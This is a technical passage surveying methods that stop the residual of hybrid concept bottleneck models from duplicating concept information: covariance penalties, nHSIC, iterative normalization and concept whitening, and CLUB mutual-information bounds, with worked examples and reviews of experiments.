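Residual 2 in the batch of four knees is the exclusive-or of the two concepts. Suppose each kind of narrowing occurs in half of all knees, independently of the other, and the label is "uneven narrowing", meaning narrowing on exactly one side. The residual then equals the label. Its covariance with each concept is zero across the population, so the correct cross-covariance penalty is also zero, whatever its weight.

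Suppose a knee has narrowing on both sides, but the model misses the inner side and estimates the concepts as 0 and 1. The residual comes from the same image features and repeats the mistake, so it is also 1 and the model predicts "uneven". A radiologist then corrects the first concept to 1. Both concepts now have their true values, but a label predictor that uses only the residual still predicts "uneven", as it would after any combination of corrections.

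How likely a network is to learn this depends partly on its label predictor. A single linear layer cannot compute an exclusive-or from the two concepts, so the exclusive-or has to come from the residual. A predictor with hidden layers could use either source, and the penalty does not favor the concepts.

The same problem occurs when the concepts are not evenly split. If each kind of narrowing occurs in 30% of knees, the plain exclusive-or has a covariance of 0.084 with each concept, so the loss penalizes it. The network can avoid this penalty by making the residual 0 when neither side is narrowed, 0.6 when exactly one is, and −0.8 when both are. Both covariances are again exactly zero, and the label is "uneven" whenever the residual exceeds 0.3.

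Measuring nonlinear dependence one concept at a time would also miss the original example, because the exclusive-or of two evenly split concepts is independent of each one alone. The measure has to consider the concepts jointly. The product of the two concepts has a covariance of −1/8 with the exclusive-or, so one could detect the dependence by adding that product as an extra column of $C$. But the 112 concepts of CUB form 6,216 pairs, and a residual could also encode a combination of three concepts.

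A residual with no linear correlation to any concept satisfies the penalty but can still encode the entire concept set, as a counting argument on CUB shows. Every species in CUB has one fixed concept profile. Suppose a residual dimension also has one fixed value per species, making it a list of 200 numbers. Zero covariance with the 112 concepts imposes 112 linear conditions on that list, which leaves at least 88 degrees of freedom. Only one of these corresponds to adding the same constant to every species. Barring coincidences, the others allow a single list to give each species a different number. That number identifies the species, which determines all 112 concepts.

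Zero covariance implies independence if the concepts and the residual are jointly normal, or if there is just one yes-or-no concept and one yes-or-no residual dimension. A typical hybrid model, which has many concepts and a continuous residual, meets neither condition.

### What happens in trained models

Traeuble and colleagues tested the covariance penalty on 240,000 simulated cells from 150 donors, so they knew the right answer. Their model represents each cell by named concepts, including whether it comes from the ileum (the last part of the small intestine), and by a residual made up of unknown factors. Donor identity is not a concept, so the residual has to supply it. After training, they applied the generative counterpart of a concept correction to cells from 20 donors absent from the training data. They switched each cell's tissue concept to "ileum", kept its residual and generated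 a new cell.

The score is the distance from the edited cells to the donor's real ileum cells, divided by the distance from a pooled ileum population to the donor's real ileum cells. A score below 1 means the edited cells are closer to the donor's real cells than the pooled population is.

They ran two simulations. In one, being in the ileum shifts gene activity by the same amount for every donor. In the other, 150 genes carry a signature that differs between donors and averages to zero across donors, and the ileum triples its strength. Tissue has no covariance with those genes, but their variance is nine times as high in the ileum. This resembles the earlier residual that is 0 when a concept is absent and switches sign at random when it is present. If the residual stores the signature at the strength it had in the original tissue, it also stores information about that tissue, and switching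 the concept to ileum leaves the signature too weak.

They compared covariance with a kernel penalty, the normalized Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (nHSIC). For each pair of cases $i$ and $j$ in a batch of $n$, it computes the similarity of their concepts $c$ and the similarity of their residuals $r$:

$$A_{ij} = e^{-\|c_i - c_j\|^2/2\sigma_c^2}, \qquad B_{ij} = e^{-\|r_i - r_j\|^2/2\sigma_r^2}.$$

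The widths $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ are the median squared distances between cases. The penalty then centres both tables and measures how well they match:

$$\mathrm{nHSIC} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(AHBH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(AHAH)\,\mathrm{tr}(BHBH)}}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

It runs from 0 for no dependence to 1 for full dependence. For the four knees, it is 0.70 for the copy of concept 1 and 0.17 for the exclusive-or, so it does detect the exclusive-or, but much more weakly than the copy.

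| Simulation | Penalty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift for all donors | Covariance | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Same shift for all donors | nHSIC | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Same shift for all donors | Both | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2.02 |
| Signature tripled | Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Signature tripled | nHSIC | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Signature tripled | Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

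The covariance penalty works well when the concept shifts the average, but fails at every penalty weight when the concept changes only the spread. This is good evidence that the gap in the theory can matter in a trained network. But the result comes from a single random seed, and the score measures how faithful a generated cell is, so the size of the effect may not carry over to how a classifier responds to corrections.

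Among models closer to hybrid classifiers, the one in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) also uses a kernel criterion, HSIC. It combines HSIC with an adversarial loss to separate concept embeddings from a vector of concept-irrelevant features. A decoder has to reconstruct the original features from both, so that the separation does not discard useful information. In text, Madsen and colleagues trained language models that route their predictions through known concepts and an unknown part. With more computing power, the models separated the two more cleanly and relied more on the concepts. This comparison is between models of different scale, so it does not measure how much a separation loss contributes.

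### Weight, batch size and cost

Raising the weight of a covariance penalty can help remove linear dependence, but it cannot make the penalty act on a dependence whose covariance is zero. Traeuble and colleagues raised the weight from 0.5 to 10 on real cells from patients with inflammatory bowel disease. The relative change in the model's output when they switched the tissue concept grew from 0.04 to 0.22, but the edited cells came no closer to the real ones. Using covariance and nHSIC together at weight 10 raised the change to 0.67 and reduced the error ratio from 0.96 to 0.41.

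The same combination had failed at weight 5 in both simulations, where the edits were large but produced results far from any real cell. A weight that works on one dataset may therefore fail on another, and responsiveness alone is a poor guide for choosing the weight.

Driving the covariance to zero may also be the wrong goal for some designs. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models the covariance between concepts and residual and uses it to update the residual when someone corrects a concept. If that covariance were zero, the correction would not change the residual.

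Small batches make the penalty noisy. In a batch of $b$ examples, two unrelated variables have a squared correlation of $1/(b-1)$ on average. With CUB's 112 concepts and a 64-dimensional residual, there are 7,168 pairs, so even a fully independent residual would receive a scaled penalty of about 114 in batches of 64 and about 14 in batches of 512. A perfect copy of one concept in one residual dimension adds only about 1. Over many batches, the chance correlations largely cancel out in the gradient, while a real copy pushes it in the same direction every time. Without scaling, however, the chance covariances also keep pushing the residual to shrink, because smaller activations make them smaller. The noise is worst for rare concepts. For example, a batch of 64 has only about three images from each CIFAR-100 superclass, which is very little data for estimating a covariance.

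Traeuble and colleagues used batches of 512 and did not examine how batch size affects their kernel estimate. The computation for the covariance penalty grows in proportion to the batch size, while the computation for nHSIC grows with the square of the batch size. For the CUB dimensions and a batch of 512, the cross-covariance matrix takes about 3.7 million multiplications and the distances for the kernel tables take about 46 million. Both are small compared with the computation needed to run an image network on 512 photographs.

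## How does iterative normalization separate the residual from the concepts?

Iterative normalization is a layer between the bottleneck and the label predictor. It transforms the concept and residual units together so that their linear correlations shrink or disappear, without needing an extra loss term. But the transformation mixes the units, which makes it harder to say what correcting a concept means. Also, a residual unit that copies a concept exactly is still a copy after the layer.

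### Whitening

Whitening is a linear transformation that gives a set of variables zero mean, unit variance and no correlation with one another. Many transformations do this, because rotating whitened data leaves it white. Hybrid models use zero-phase component analysis (ZCA). Let $z$ be the vector of one case's concept and residual units, $\mu$ its average over the batch and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. Write $\Sigma = D\Lambda D^\top$, where the columns of $D$ are the eigenvectors, which are uncorrelated directions in the data, and $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each of them. The whitened vector is

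$$z' = D\,\Lambda^{-1/2} D^\top (z-\mu).$$

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, expresses the case in the directions of $D$, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and returns to the original coordinates. The last step keeps each output as close to its own input as whitening allows, so the unit for "bone spur" still mostly represents bone spurs.

Computing eigenvectors is slow on graphics processors and can fail to converge. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, avoided it with Newton's method, which needs only matrix multiplications. Their aim was to train ordinary image networks faster, and concepts played no part in it. The procedure first divides the covariance matrix by its trace, the sum of all the variances, so that the eigenvalues add up to 1. It then repeats one update $T$ times:

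$$\Sigma_N = \frac{\Sigma}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad P_0 = I, \qquad P_k = \tfrac12\big(3P_{k-1} - P_{k-1}^3\,\Sigma_N\big).$$

The whitening matrix is $P_T/\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$. Along an eigenvector with normalized eigenvalue $\lambda$, the update changes a single number, $p \leftarrow \tfrac12(3p - \lambda p^3)$. This number stops changing when $\lambda p^2 = 1$, the scaling that brings the variance to 1. With 128 units, a forward and backward pass took 13.9 milliseconds with five iterations and 35.0 milliseconds with eigendecomposition.

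### How much correlation survives

Take the bone spur from earlier and the residual unit that matches it in 90% of knees. Scaled to unit variance, the two have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.8 for the direction in which the units agree and 0.2 for the direction in which they differ. After division by the trace of 2, these become 0.9 and 0.1. The stretch for the first direction starts at 1, moves to 1.050 and then to 1.054, where it stays. The stretch for the second moves from 1 to 1.45 and 2.02, still well short of its target of 3.16. After two iterations the variances are therefore $0.9 \times 1.054^2 = 1.00$ and $0.1 \times 2.02^2 = 0.41$, and the correlation is

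$$\frac{1.00-0.41}{1.00+0.41} = 0.42 .$$

Five iterations leave a correlation of about 0.003. A small $T$ thus acts like a weak penalty, reducing the correlation without removing it.

The separation is weaker in a larger layer. The trace is larger there, so each normalized eigenvalue is smaller, and a direction with a small eigenvalue grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per iteration. The last column of the table shows the same pair in a layer with 30 other units, all of unit variance and uncorrelated with everything else.

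| Iterations $T$ | Correlation, 2 units | Correlation, 32 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.000 | 0.10 |

Real layers have unequal variances, so these values are only a guide, but they suggest that two iterations do very little in a layer of realistic size.

Closer copies are also harder to separate. With two units, a correlation of 0.99 falls to 0.95 after two iterations and to 0.60 after five. If one unit is an exact copy of the other, the difference between them is zero and stretching it has no effect, so their correlation stays at 1 for any number of iterations $T$. A covariance penalty would be at its largest in that case.

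Running more iterations also has drawbacks. Huang and colleagues trained image networks with $T$ set to 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7. Training was least efficient at $T = 0$ and $T = 7$, and test error was also clearly worse at $T = 7$. Directions with little variance often contain noise, and full whitening amplifies that noise to the same scale as everything else. Huang and colleagues settled on five iterations.

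### A layer instead of a loss

A decorrelation loss has a weight that sets how much accuracy the network should give up for less correlation. Iterative normalization has no such weight, but one still has to choose $T$, which is not easy. *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization* (2021) describes the same trade-off between the degree of whitening and the noise that comes with it as difficult to optimise. Dividing the units into groups and whitening each group separately saves computation, but in a hybrid model, a concept and its copy could land in different groups, and the layer would then not remove their correlation.

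A loss that penalizes correlation pushes the feature extractor to stop copying the concepts into the residual. The layer instead applies a linear map that is normally invertible, so the concept and residual units together hold as much information after it as before. The network isn't penalized for any correlation that remains when $T$ is small. Gradients still pass through the layer, so it can change what the network learns. On the complete version of CUB, it lowered accuracy under random concepts about as much as the decorrelation loss did.

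Whitening decorrelates every pair of units, so it also removes correlation between the concepts. Real concepts are often correlated, as "airplane" and "sky" are. If two graded concepts have a correlation of 0.8, no two uncorrelated units can match both perfectly. The highest average correlation between unit and concept is then 0.89. Yes-or-no concepts are affected less, because a threshold can still recover them. The cross-covariance penalty avoids the problem because it applies only to covariance between concepts and residual dimensions.

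Finally, the layer uses batch statistics during training, so a case's whitened values depend on the other cases in its batch. For CUB's 112 concepts and a residual of 64 dimensions, the layer has 176 units, but a batch of 64 photographs can vary in at most 63 directions. At least 113 directions therefore have no variance in that batch, and the right stretch for them can't be estimated from it. At test time the layer uses running averages of $\mu$ and of the whitening matrix, which decorrelate new cases only if those cases resemble the training data.

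### Where to make a correction

In the two-unit example, full whitening turns the pair $(c, r)$ of concept and residual into

$$c' = 1.49\,c - 0.75\,r, \qquad r' = 1.49\,r - 0.75\,c.$$

Code "spur" as +1 and "no spur" as −1, and the residual unit likewise. There are then four kinds of knee.

| Concept | Residual | Share of knees | Whitened concept | Whitened residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | +0.75 | +0.75 |
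| +1 | −1 | 5% | +2.24 | −2.24 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −2.24 | +2.24 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The last two columns are uncorrelated. But a radiologist who wants to set the whitened unit to "spur" has no single number to enter, since the unit is 0.75 for some knees with a spur and 2.24 for others. Thresholding the unit at zero solves this by turning it back into a yes or no. However, the recovered concept then has a correlation of 0.45 with the whitened residual, because only the values before thresholding were uncorrelated with it.

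The whitened residual also contains more information about the concept than the original residual. Each of its four values occurs with only one value of the concept, so its mutual information with the concept rises from 0.53 bits to 1 bit. The layer has mixed the concept into the residual, and a flexible label predictor could recover the concept from it.

A knee with a spur that both units miss is in the bottom row, with whitened values of −0.75 and −0.75. There are two places to correct this error.

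- Before the layer, the radiologist changes the concept input from −1 to +1, and the layer recomputes both outputs. The knee moves to the second row, and its whitened residual becomes −2.24, a value that goes with a spur.
- After the layer, she overwrites the concept output only. The whitened residual stays at −0.75, which in training occurred only in knees without a spur, because it still contains the mistaken estimate.

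The correction has to be made where the concept loss acts during training, because a unit has a known meaning only there. If the loss acts before the layer, the model has to run the layer again after each correction. If it acts after the layer, the correction has a clear meaning but leaves part of the old estimate in the residual. Training may lead to a better arrangement than the one in the table, but this one would already satisfy a loss that depends only on getting the yes or no right.

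### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) was the first paper to use whitening to align a network's units with concepts. Its module whitens a layer with Newton's method and then rotates it. Whitened data stays white under any rotation, so the method chooses the rotation that gives example images of concept $j$ the highest average activation on axis $j$. Training alternates between ordinary steps on the classification loss and an update of the rotation every 20 batches.

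The module replaced a normalization layer in networks already trained to recognise scenes, which were then trained for one more pass over the data. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points in the four networks tested. The similarity between activations for different concepts, divided by the similarity within one concept, averaged 0.94 in a standard network, 0.85 in one with an added concept loss, and 0.35 with concept whitening. The high ratio with the concept loss suggests that a network can learn to tell concepts apart without giving them separate directions.

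The axes without an assigned concept resemble a residual, since the rest of the network can use them freely. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this arrangement by classifying whether handwritten digits were below 4. They aligned two axes with "is 1" and "is 2" and left others free to learn "is 3". They could then predict any of the three concepts from any axis. Besides nonlinear dependence, they attribute this to each axis in an image layer being a grid of values, one per image position, while the usual purity checks reduce that grid to a single number. Whitening treats each position as a separate sample, so it doesn't remove correlation between one position on one axis and another position on the next. Hybrid CBMs that whiten a plain vector of units avoid this correlation between positions.

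Chen and colleagues thought that complete decorrelation might be too strict for concepts like "airplane" and "sky". They suggested whitening between groups of related concepts while allowing correlation within each group. This would also suit a hybrid model, with all the concepts in one group and the residual in another.

### A game of tag

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) used iterative normalization to keep a residual from encoding the concepts. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards which action to take. The network in this paper controlled the defending team in a game of tag, where defenders tag attackers to stop them from reaching a goal. The teams had two, three or five players each.

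The network predicts concepts such as whether an opponent is within range, which strategy the attackers follow, which opponent to pursue, and the opponents' relative orientation and position. A whitening layer with $T = 2$ iterations acts on the concept and residual units together. The researchers kept $T$ low because more iterations destabilised training. The concept loss and corrections both apply after this layer. For categorical concepts, the model first converts the whitened units into probabilities, and a correction overwrites those probabilities.

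The experiment compared a model with all five concepts and no residual, a hybrid with only the range, strategy and target concepts, and a baseline with no concepts. In the corrected games, a program supplied the true concept values at every step.

| Game | All concepts, no residual | After correction | Hybrid | After correction | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 against 2 | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% | 19% |
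| Simulated, 3 against 3 | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% | 16% |
| Simulated, 5 against 5 | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% | 31% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% | 35% |

These are the defenders' win rates, from two training runs per model, with 100 games in simulation and 20 on the robots. Correction produced only one statistically significant gain, from 25% to 95%.

The residual did supply information missing from the concepts. A model with the same three concepts but no residual won 23% of the two-player games, compared with 51% for the hybrid. But the hybrid's win rate in those games varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

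Correction did not help the hybrid on the robots. The researchers conjecture that the residual carried observations distorted by the move from simulation to reality, which corrections cannot fix. That is plausible, and the layer's running averages came from simulation too. But a simpler explanation is that the hybrid had no units for orientation and position. When the researchers corrected only those two concepts in the model without a residual, it won 80% of its games on the robots, compared with 20% when they corrected only range, strategy and target. The hybrid's failure would therefore be expected even if its residual duplicated nothing.

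The study provides even less evidence about whitening itself, because every model contained the whitening layer. The smallest hybrid had 9 concept units and 23 residual units, the same size as the larger layer in the example above. In that example, two iterations lowered a correlation only from 0.80 to 0.78.

### Later use

The method's developers soon replaced whitening with a mutual-information penalty, in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023). They objected that whitening forces the concepts to be uncorrelated with one another, when they may be correlated, and does the same to the residual's dimensions. Several of the same researchers then included iterative normalization in the 2023 benchmark of hybrid models, where Zabounidis and colleagues judged the mutual-information penalty the most effective.

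More recent hybrid designs tend not to use whitening. The hybrid CBMs that Espinosa Zarlenga trained in 2026 have unconstrained residual activations, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) controls its side channel with dropout. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a supervised vector to represent each concept in multi-agent games. Concept whitening is still used for its original purpose. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it, including the Newton iteration, to align the features of a network that classifies crystals.

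## How does a mutual-information penalty estimated with CLUB work?

Penalizing the mutual information between concepts and residual also penalizes the nonlinear copies that decorrelation losses and whitening leave in place. But computing mutual information requires probability distributions that are unknown for a trained network. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) proposed an estimate that needs only examples. Its contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) compares how probable a case's residual is given its own concepts with how probable it is given the concepts of other cases. A second network has to learn these probabilities, and most of the method's weaknesses come from that network.

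### Why minimisation calls for an upper bound

Write $c$ for the concepts and $r$ for the residual. Their mutual information is

$$I(C;R) = \mathbb{E}_{p(c,r)}\big[\ln p(r\mid c) - \ln p(r)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{p(c,r)}$ is the average over true pairs, meaning concepts and residual from the same case. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. A hybrid model produces as many pairs $(c, r)$ as there are images, but it gives no formula for $p(r\mid c)$ or $p(r)$.

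Most neural estimators of mutual information produce a lower bound. This works for increasing mutual information, because if the bound reaches 2 nats, the true value is at least 2. It doesn't work for removing duplication, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of shared information, and training could reach zero just by making the estimator worse. An upper bound of 0.1 nats guarantees that the residual and the concepts share at most 0.1 nats.

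### The bound and its proof

CLUB is the average log-probability of the residual on true pairs, minus the same average on shuffled pairs:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(c,r)}\big[\ln p(r\mid c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(c)}\mathbb{E}_{p(r)}\big[\ln p(r\mid c)\big].$$

A shuffled pair combines the concepts of one case with the residual of another, drawn independently.

For the residual unit that matches the concept "bone spur" in 90% of knees, $\ln p(r\mid c)$ on true pairs is $\ln 0.9$ nine times out of ten and $\ln 0.1$ otherwise, which averages −0.33. Shuffled pairs match only half the time, so their average is −1.20. CLUB is the difference, 0.88 nats. The true mutual information is 0.37 nats, so CLUB is a valid upper bound here but more than twice the true value.

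To prove the bound in general, subtract the mutual information from CLUB. The average of $\ln p(r\mid c)$ over true pairs occurs in both and cancels, which leaves

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} - I(C;R) = \mathbb{E}_{p(r)}\Big[\ln p(r) - \mathbb{E}_{p(c)}\big[\ln p(r\mid c)\big]\Big].$$

Here $p(r)$ is the average of $p(r\mid c)$ over all concept values. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and the bracket cannot be negative. It is zero everywhere only if $p(r\mid c)$ is the same for every $c$, meaning that $r$ and $c$ are independent.

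The gap also equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, where $P$ is the distribution of shuffled pairs and $Q$ is the distribution of true pairs. This divergence is the average of $\ln (P/Q)$ under $P$, and it measures how badly $Q$ describes data that come from $P$. It is infinite if shuffling creates combinations that never occur in true pairs, which happens when a residual unit copies a yes-or-no concept perfectly. CLUB is then infinite, even though the unit and the concept share only 0.69 nats of information.

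### The Gaussian case

Let $c$ and $r$ be jointly normal with unit variance and correlation $\rho$. Given $c$, the residual is then normal with mean $\rho c$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, so

$$\ln p(r\mid c) = \text{constant} - \frac{(r-\rho c)^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}.$$

On true pairs, the squared term averages $1-\rho^2$. On shuffled pairs, $r$ and $c$ are independent and it averages $1+\rho^2$. The constant cancels, and

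$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \frac{(1+\rho^2)-(1-\rho^2)}{2(1-\rho^2)} = \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad I(C;R) = -\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

For a correlation of 0.8, CLUB is 0.64/0.36 = 1.78 nats and the true value is 0.51.

| Correlation | Mutual information (nats) | CLUB (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 0.95 | 1.16 | 9.26 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 49.3 |

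Both columns fall to zero together, as a penalty requires. CLUB is about twice the true mutual information for weak dependence and many times larger for near-copies. Its slope grows even faster, so at a correlation of 0.99, a small reduction in correlation lowers CLUB about 100 times as much as it lowers the mutual information. The penalty therefore pushes much harder against near-copies than against weak dependence, which makes it difficult to find one weight that suits all of training.

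### Learning the conditional distribution

Since $p(r\mid c)$ is unknown, Cheng and colleagues replace it with a neural network $q(r\mid c)$, which takes the concepts as input and outputs a distribution over residuals. For each $c$, their $q$ gives a mean and a variance of a normal distribution. The estimate keeps the same form, with $q$ in place of $p$. But it is no longer always an upper bound, as one can see by writing it as

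$$I_q = I(C;R) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(c)p(r)\,\|\,q(r\mid c)p(c)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(c,r)\,\|\,q(r\mid c)p(c)\big).$$

The first divergence measures how poorly $q$ fits shuffled pairs, and the second how poorly it fits true pairs. If $q$ fits the true pairs at least as well as the shuffled ones, the estimate is an upper bound. Otherwise it can fall below the true value by at most the second divergence. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a good $q$ yields either an upper bound or an estimate with a small error. Fitting $q$ by maximum likelihood, which raises the average of $\ln q(r\mid c)$ on true pairs, reduces the second divergence.

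If $q$ is poor, the estimate may no longer be an upper bound, even in the Gaussian case. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, but $q$ has so far learned a slope of only 0.2 and the best-fitting variance for that slope, 0.72. The estimate is then 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.72 = 0.22 nats, less than half the true mutual information of 0.51 nats.

In their own tests of CLUB, Cheng and colleagues drew 20-dimensional normal variables with a known mutual information of 2 to 10 nats and trained each estimator on batches of 64. They report that CLUB had the lowest bias of the estimators compared. With the exact conditional distribution, however, CLUB would return 34 nats when the true value is 10, an error of 24 nats, while an estimator that always returned zero would be off by only 10. The low bias therefore probably came from an imperfect $q$, which lowered the estimate and offset the looseness of the bound. Their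 $q$ had a single hidden layer of 15 units, too few to represent 20 independent variables.

A CLUB value from a trained model depends on how well $q$ fits as well as on the residual, so it does not measure shared information in nats.

### The training loop

In a hybrid CBM, training alternates between $q$ and the main network. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. Run the main network on a batch of $N$ images to obtain concepts $c_i$ and residuals $r_i$.
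2. Hold the main network fixed and update $q$ to raise the average of $\ln q(r_i\mid c_i)$.
3. For each image $i$, compute $\ln q(r_i\mid c_i)$ and subtract the average of $\ln q(r_j\mid c_i)$ over all images $j$ in the batch.
4. Average these differences to get the CLUB estimate, multiply it by a weight, and add it to the label loss and the concept loss.
5. Hold $q$ fixed and update the main network to lower the total.
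6. Return to step 1 with a new batch. The update has changed the relation between concepts and residual, so $q$ has to learn it again.

Step 3 scores every residual against every set of concepts, which makes 4,096 scores for a batch of 64. Cheng and colleagues also offer a sampled version that compares each case with one random partner and needs only 64 shuffled scores. Both versions have the same expected value because the estimate is a plain average of logarithms, but the sampled version is noisier. In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.8 and an exact $q$, its standard error on a batch of 64 is about 0.4 around the mean of 1.78.

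As with the covariance penalty, the CLUB penalty's gradient must not reach the concept estimates. Semi-independent training ensures this for the label loss, but implementers have to check it separately for the penalty.

### How the penalty can fail

The penalty acts only on dependence that $q$ can represent. If the residual is the exclusive-or of two evenly split concepts and the mean of $q$ is linear in the concepts, the best prediction $q$ can make is ½ whatever their values. The estimated mutual information is then exactly zero, although the true value is 0.69 nats. Adding hidden layers to $q$ solves this.

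Adding layers to $q$ does not help when the form of its output is the limitation. The $q$ of Cheng and colleagues models the residual dimensions as independent given the concepts. Suppose two residual dimensions are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and have the same sign if a knee has a bone spur and opposite signs if it doesn't. Each dimension has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 with or without a spur, so $q$ outputs the same distribution in both cases and the estimate is zero. But multiplying the two dimensions recovers the concept without error. The three-layer label predictor that Zabounidis and colleagues used for knee X-rays could exploit this copy, but the single linear layer they used for CIFAR-100 and CUB could not, because it cannot multiply its inputs.

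Exact CLUB has the same value in both directions, so $q$ could instead predict the concepts from the residual. A classifier with hidden layers would detect the copy in the two signs. But if it predicted each concept separately, it would miss the exclusive-or, because that residual is independent of either concept alone.

The main network can also change faster than $q$. Suppose $q$ has fitted the Gaussian case exactly at a correlation of 0.8. Until $q$ is next updated, the estimate is 2.2 times the covariance between concept and residual. Reversing the sign of the residual lowers the estimate from +1.78 to −1.78, and shrinking the residual to a tenth of its size lowers it to 0.18, but the true mutual information stays at 0.51 in both cases. These reductions last only until $q$ adapts to the new residual, whereas shrinking the residual lowers an unscaled covariance penalty permanently. But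 if $q$ learns slowly, the network can keep changing how the residual encodes the concepts without ever making it independent of them. Updating $q$ several times for each update of the main network should reduce the problem, though it takes more computation.

With many dimensions, $q$ also fits dependence that exists only by chance. Suppose $q$ is linear, the concepts are uncorrelated and the residual is independent of them. After fitting $n$ cases, $q$ still has a small accidental slope for each pair of concept and residual dimension, and the estimate on those same cases averages roughly the number of pairs divided by $n$. For the 112 concepts of CUB, a 64-dimensional residual and 5,000 training photographs, that would be about 1.4 nats, although the true dependence is zero. CLUB gives a similar value, 1.78 nats, for a real correlation of 0.8 in a single pair. On new photographs, the accidental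 slopes add nothing to the estimate on average, so a check of a finished model should fit $q$ on one set of cases and compute CLUB on another.

Independence is not always enough to make user corrections work under joint training, where the label predictor learns from estimated concepts. Suppose a concept decides the label, and the model estimates it wrongly in 10% of cases, whether the concept is present or absent. A residual that is 1 exactly when the estimate is wrong is independent of the concept, so the penalty permits it. The label predictor can then always be right by reversing the estimate whenever the residual is 1. If a user corrects such an estimate, the predictor reverses the corrected value and a right answer becomes wrong. An extreme case like this is unlikely, because a network that could detect the error would usually lower its concept loss by fixing the estimate. Semi-independent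 training removes the incentive to encode errors in the residual, because the label predictor trains only on correct concepts.

### Alternatives to CLUB

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues that most resembles a hybrid CBM splits an image's representation into two parts. One part holds the content, such as which digit the image shows, and the other holds the domain, the dataset the image comes from. A penalty on the mutual information between the parts is meant to keep them separate. The network trains on labelled images from one dataset, then classifies images from another whose labels it has not seen.

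In the transfer from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to its variant MNIST-M, accuracy was 93.7% with CLUB and 94.6% with the version that needs less computation. Three lower-bound estimators reached between 83.3% and 88.4%. Two other upper bounds did worse still, at about 76%, so the advantage of the two CLUB versions cannot come only from being upper bounds. Cheng and colleagues attribute the failures of one of these other bounds to numerical instability. In the transfer from CIFAR-10 to another set of photographs, STL, the methods differed by less than two percentage points. All these figures measure classification in the new domain, which is only indirect evidence of how well each penalty separated the two parts.

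An adversarial predictor, which Koh and colleagues suggested for side channels, is also a lower-bound method. A classifier learns to predict the concepts from the residual, and the main network learns to make it fail. If the classifier outputs probabilities $q(c\mid r)$, the average log-probability it assigns to the true concepts, plus the entropy of the concepts, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the concepts and the residual. When the classifier fails, the residual may contain no concept information, or it may encode that information in a form the classifier has not yet learned.

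Kernel measures such as nHSIC need no second network that could lag behind the main one, but they are more sensitive to some forms of dependence than others. In the earlier batch of four knees, nHSIC was much lower for the exclusive-or than for the plain copy. CLUB with a flexible $q$ is not less sensitive to the exclusive-or, because in both cases $q$ can predict the residual exactly and the estimate grows without limit as $q$'s variance shrinks. However, CLUB requires training the extra network and choosing its learning rate and size.

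### From belief models to image classifiers

Oguntola and colleagues first applied CLUB to a residual used alongside named concepts. The concepts were an agent's beliefs about its surroundings, such as which of two landmarks is the target. A separate network computed the residual from the same observations, and a policy chose actions from both. The total loss was a weighted sum of the usual reinforcement-learning loss, the error in the predicted beliefs and the CLUB estimate. The network that predicted the beliefs received no gradient from the reward, so the reward could not lead it to learn false ones.

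They tested the model in a game where two agents try to hide the target landmark from an adversary. Without beliefs, the two agents earned an average reward of 1.89 per episode over five random seeds. With beliefs and a penalised residual for all players, they earned 2.21. An additional reward for predicting the other agents' beliefs raised this to 2.76. The experiment shows that a policy can still learn a simple game under the penalty. It provides no evidence on whether the penalty prevents duplication, because no version had the residual without the penalty and nobody corrected the beliefs.

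Zabounidis and colleagues made that comparison in their 2023 benchmark, with the same two losses and semi-independent training on image data. On CIFAR-100, this penalty was the only method that made accuracy collapse when the concepts were random, though they acknowledge that it did not remove all duplication.

In their 2026 paper, Zabounidis and colleagues treat the penalised model as one member of a general class they call Disentangled Concept-Residual Models. They report no loss of predictive performance, whereas in 2023 the penalised model was five points less accurate than the unregularized hybrid on the knee X-rays.

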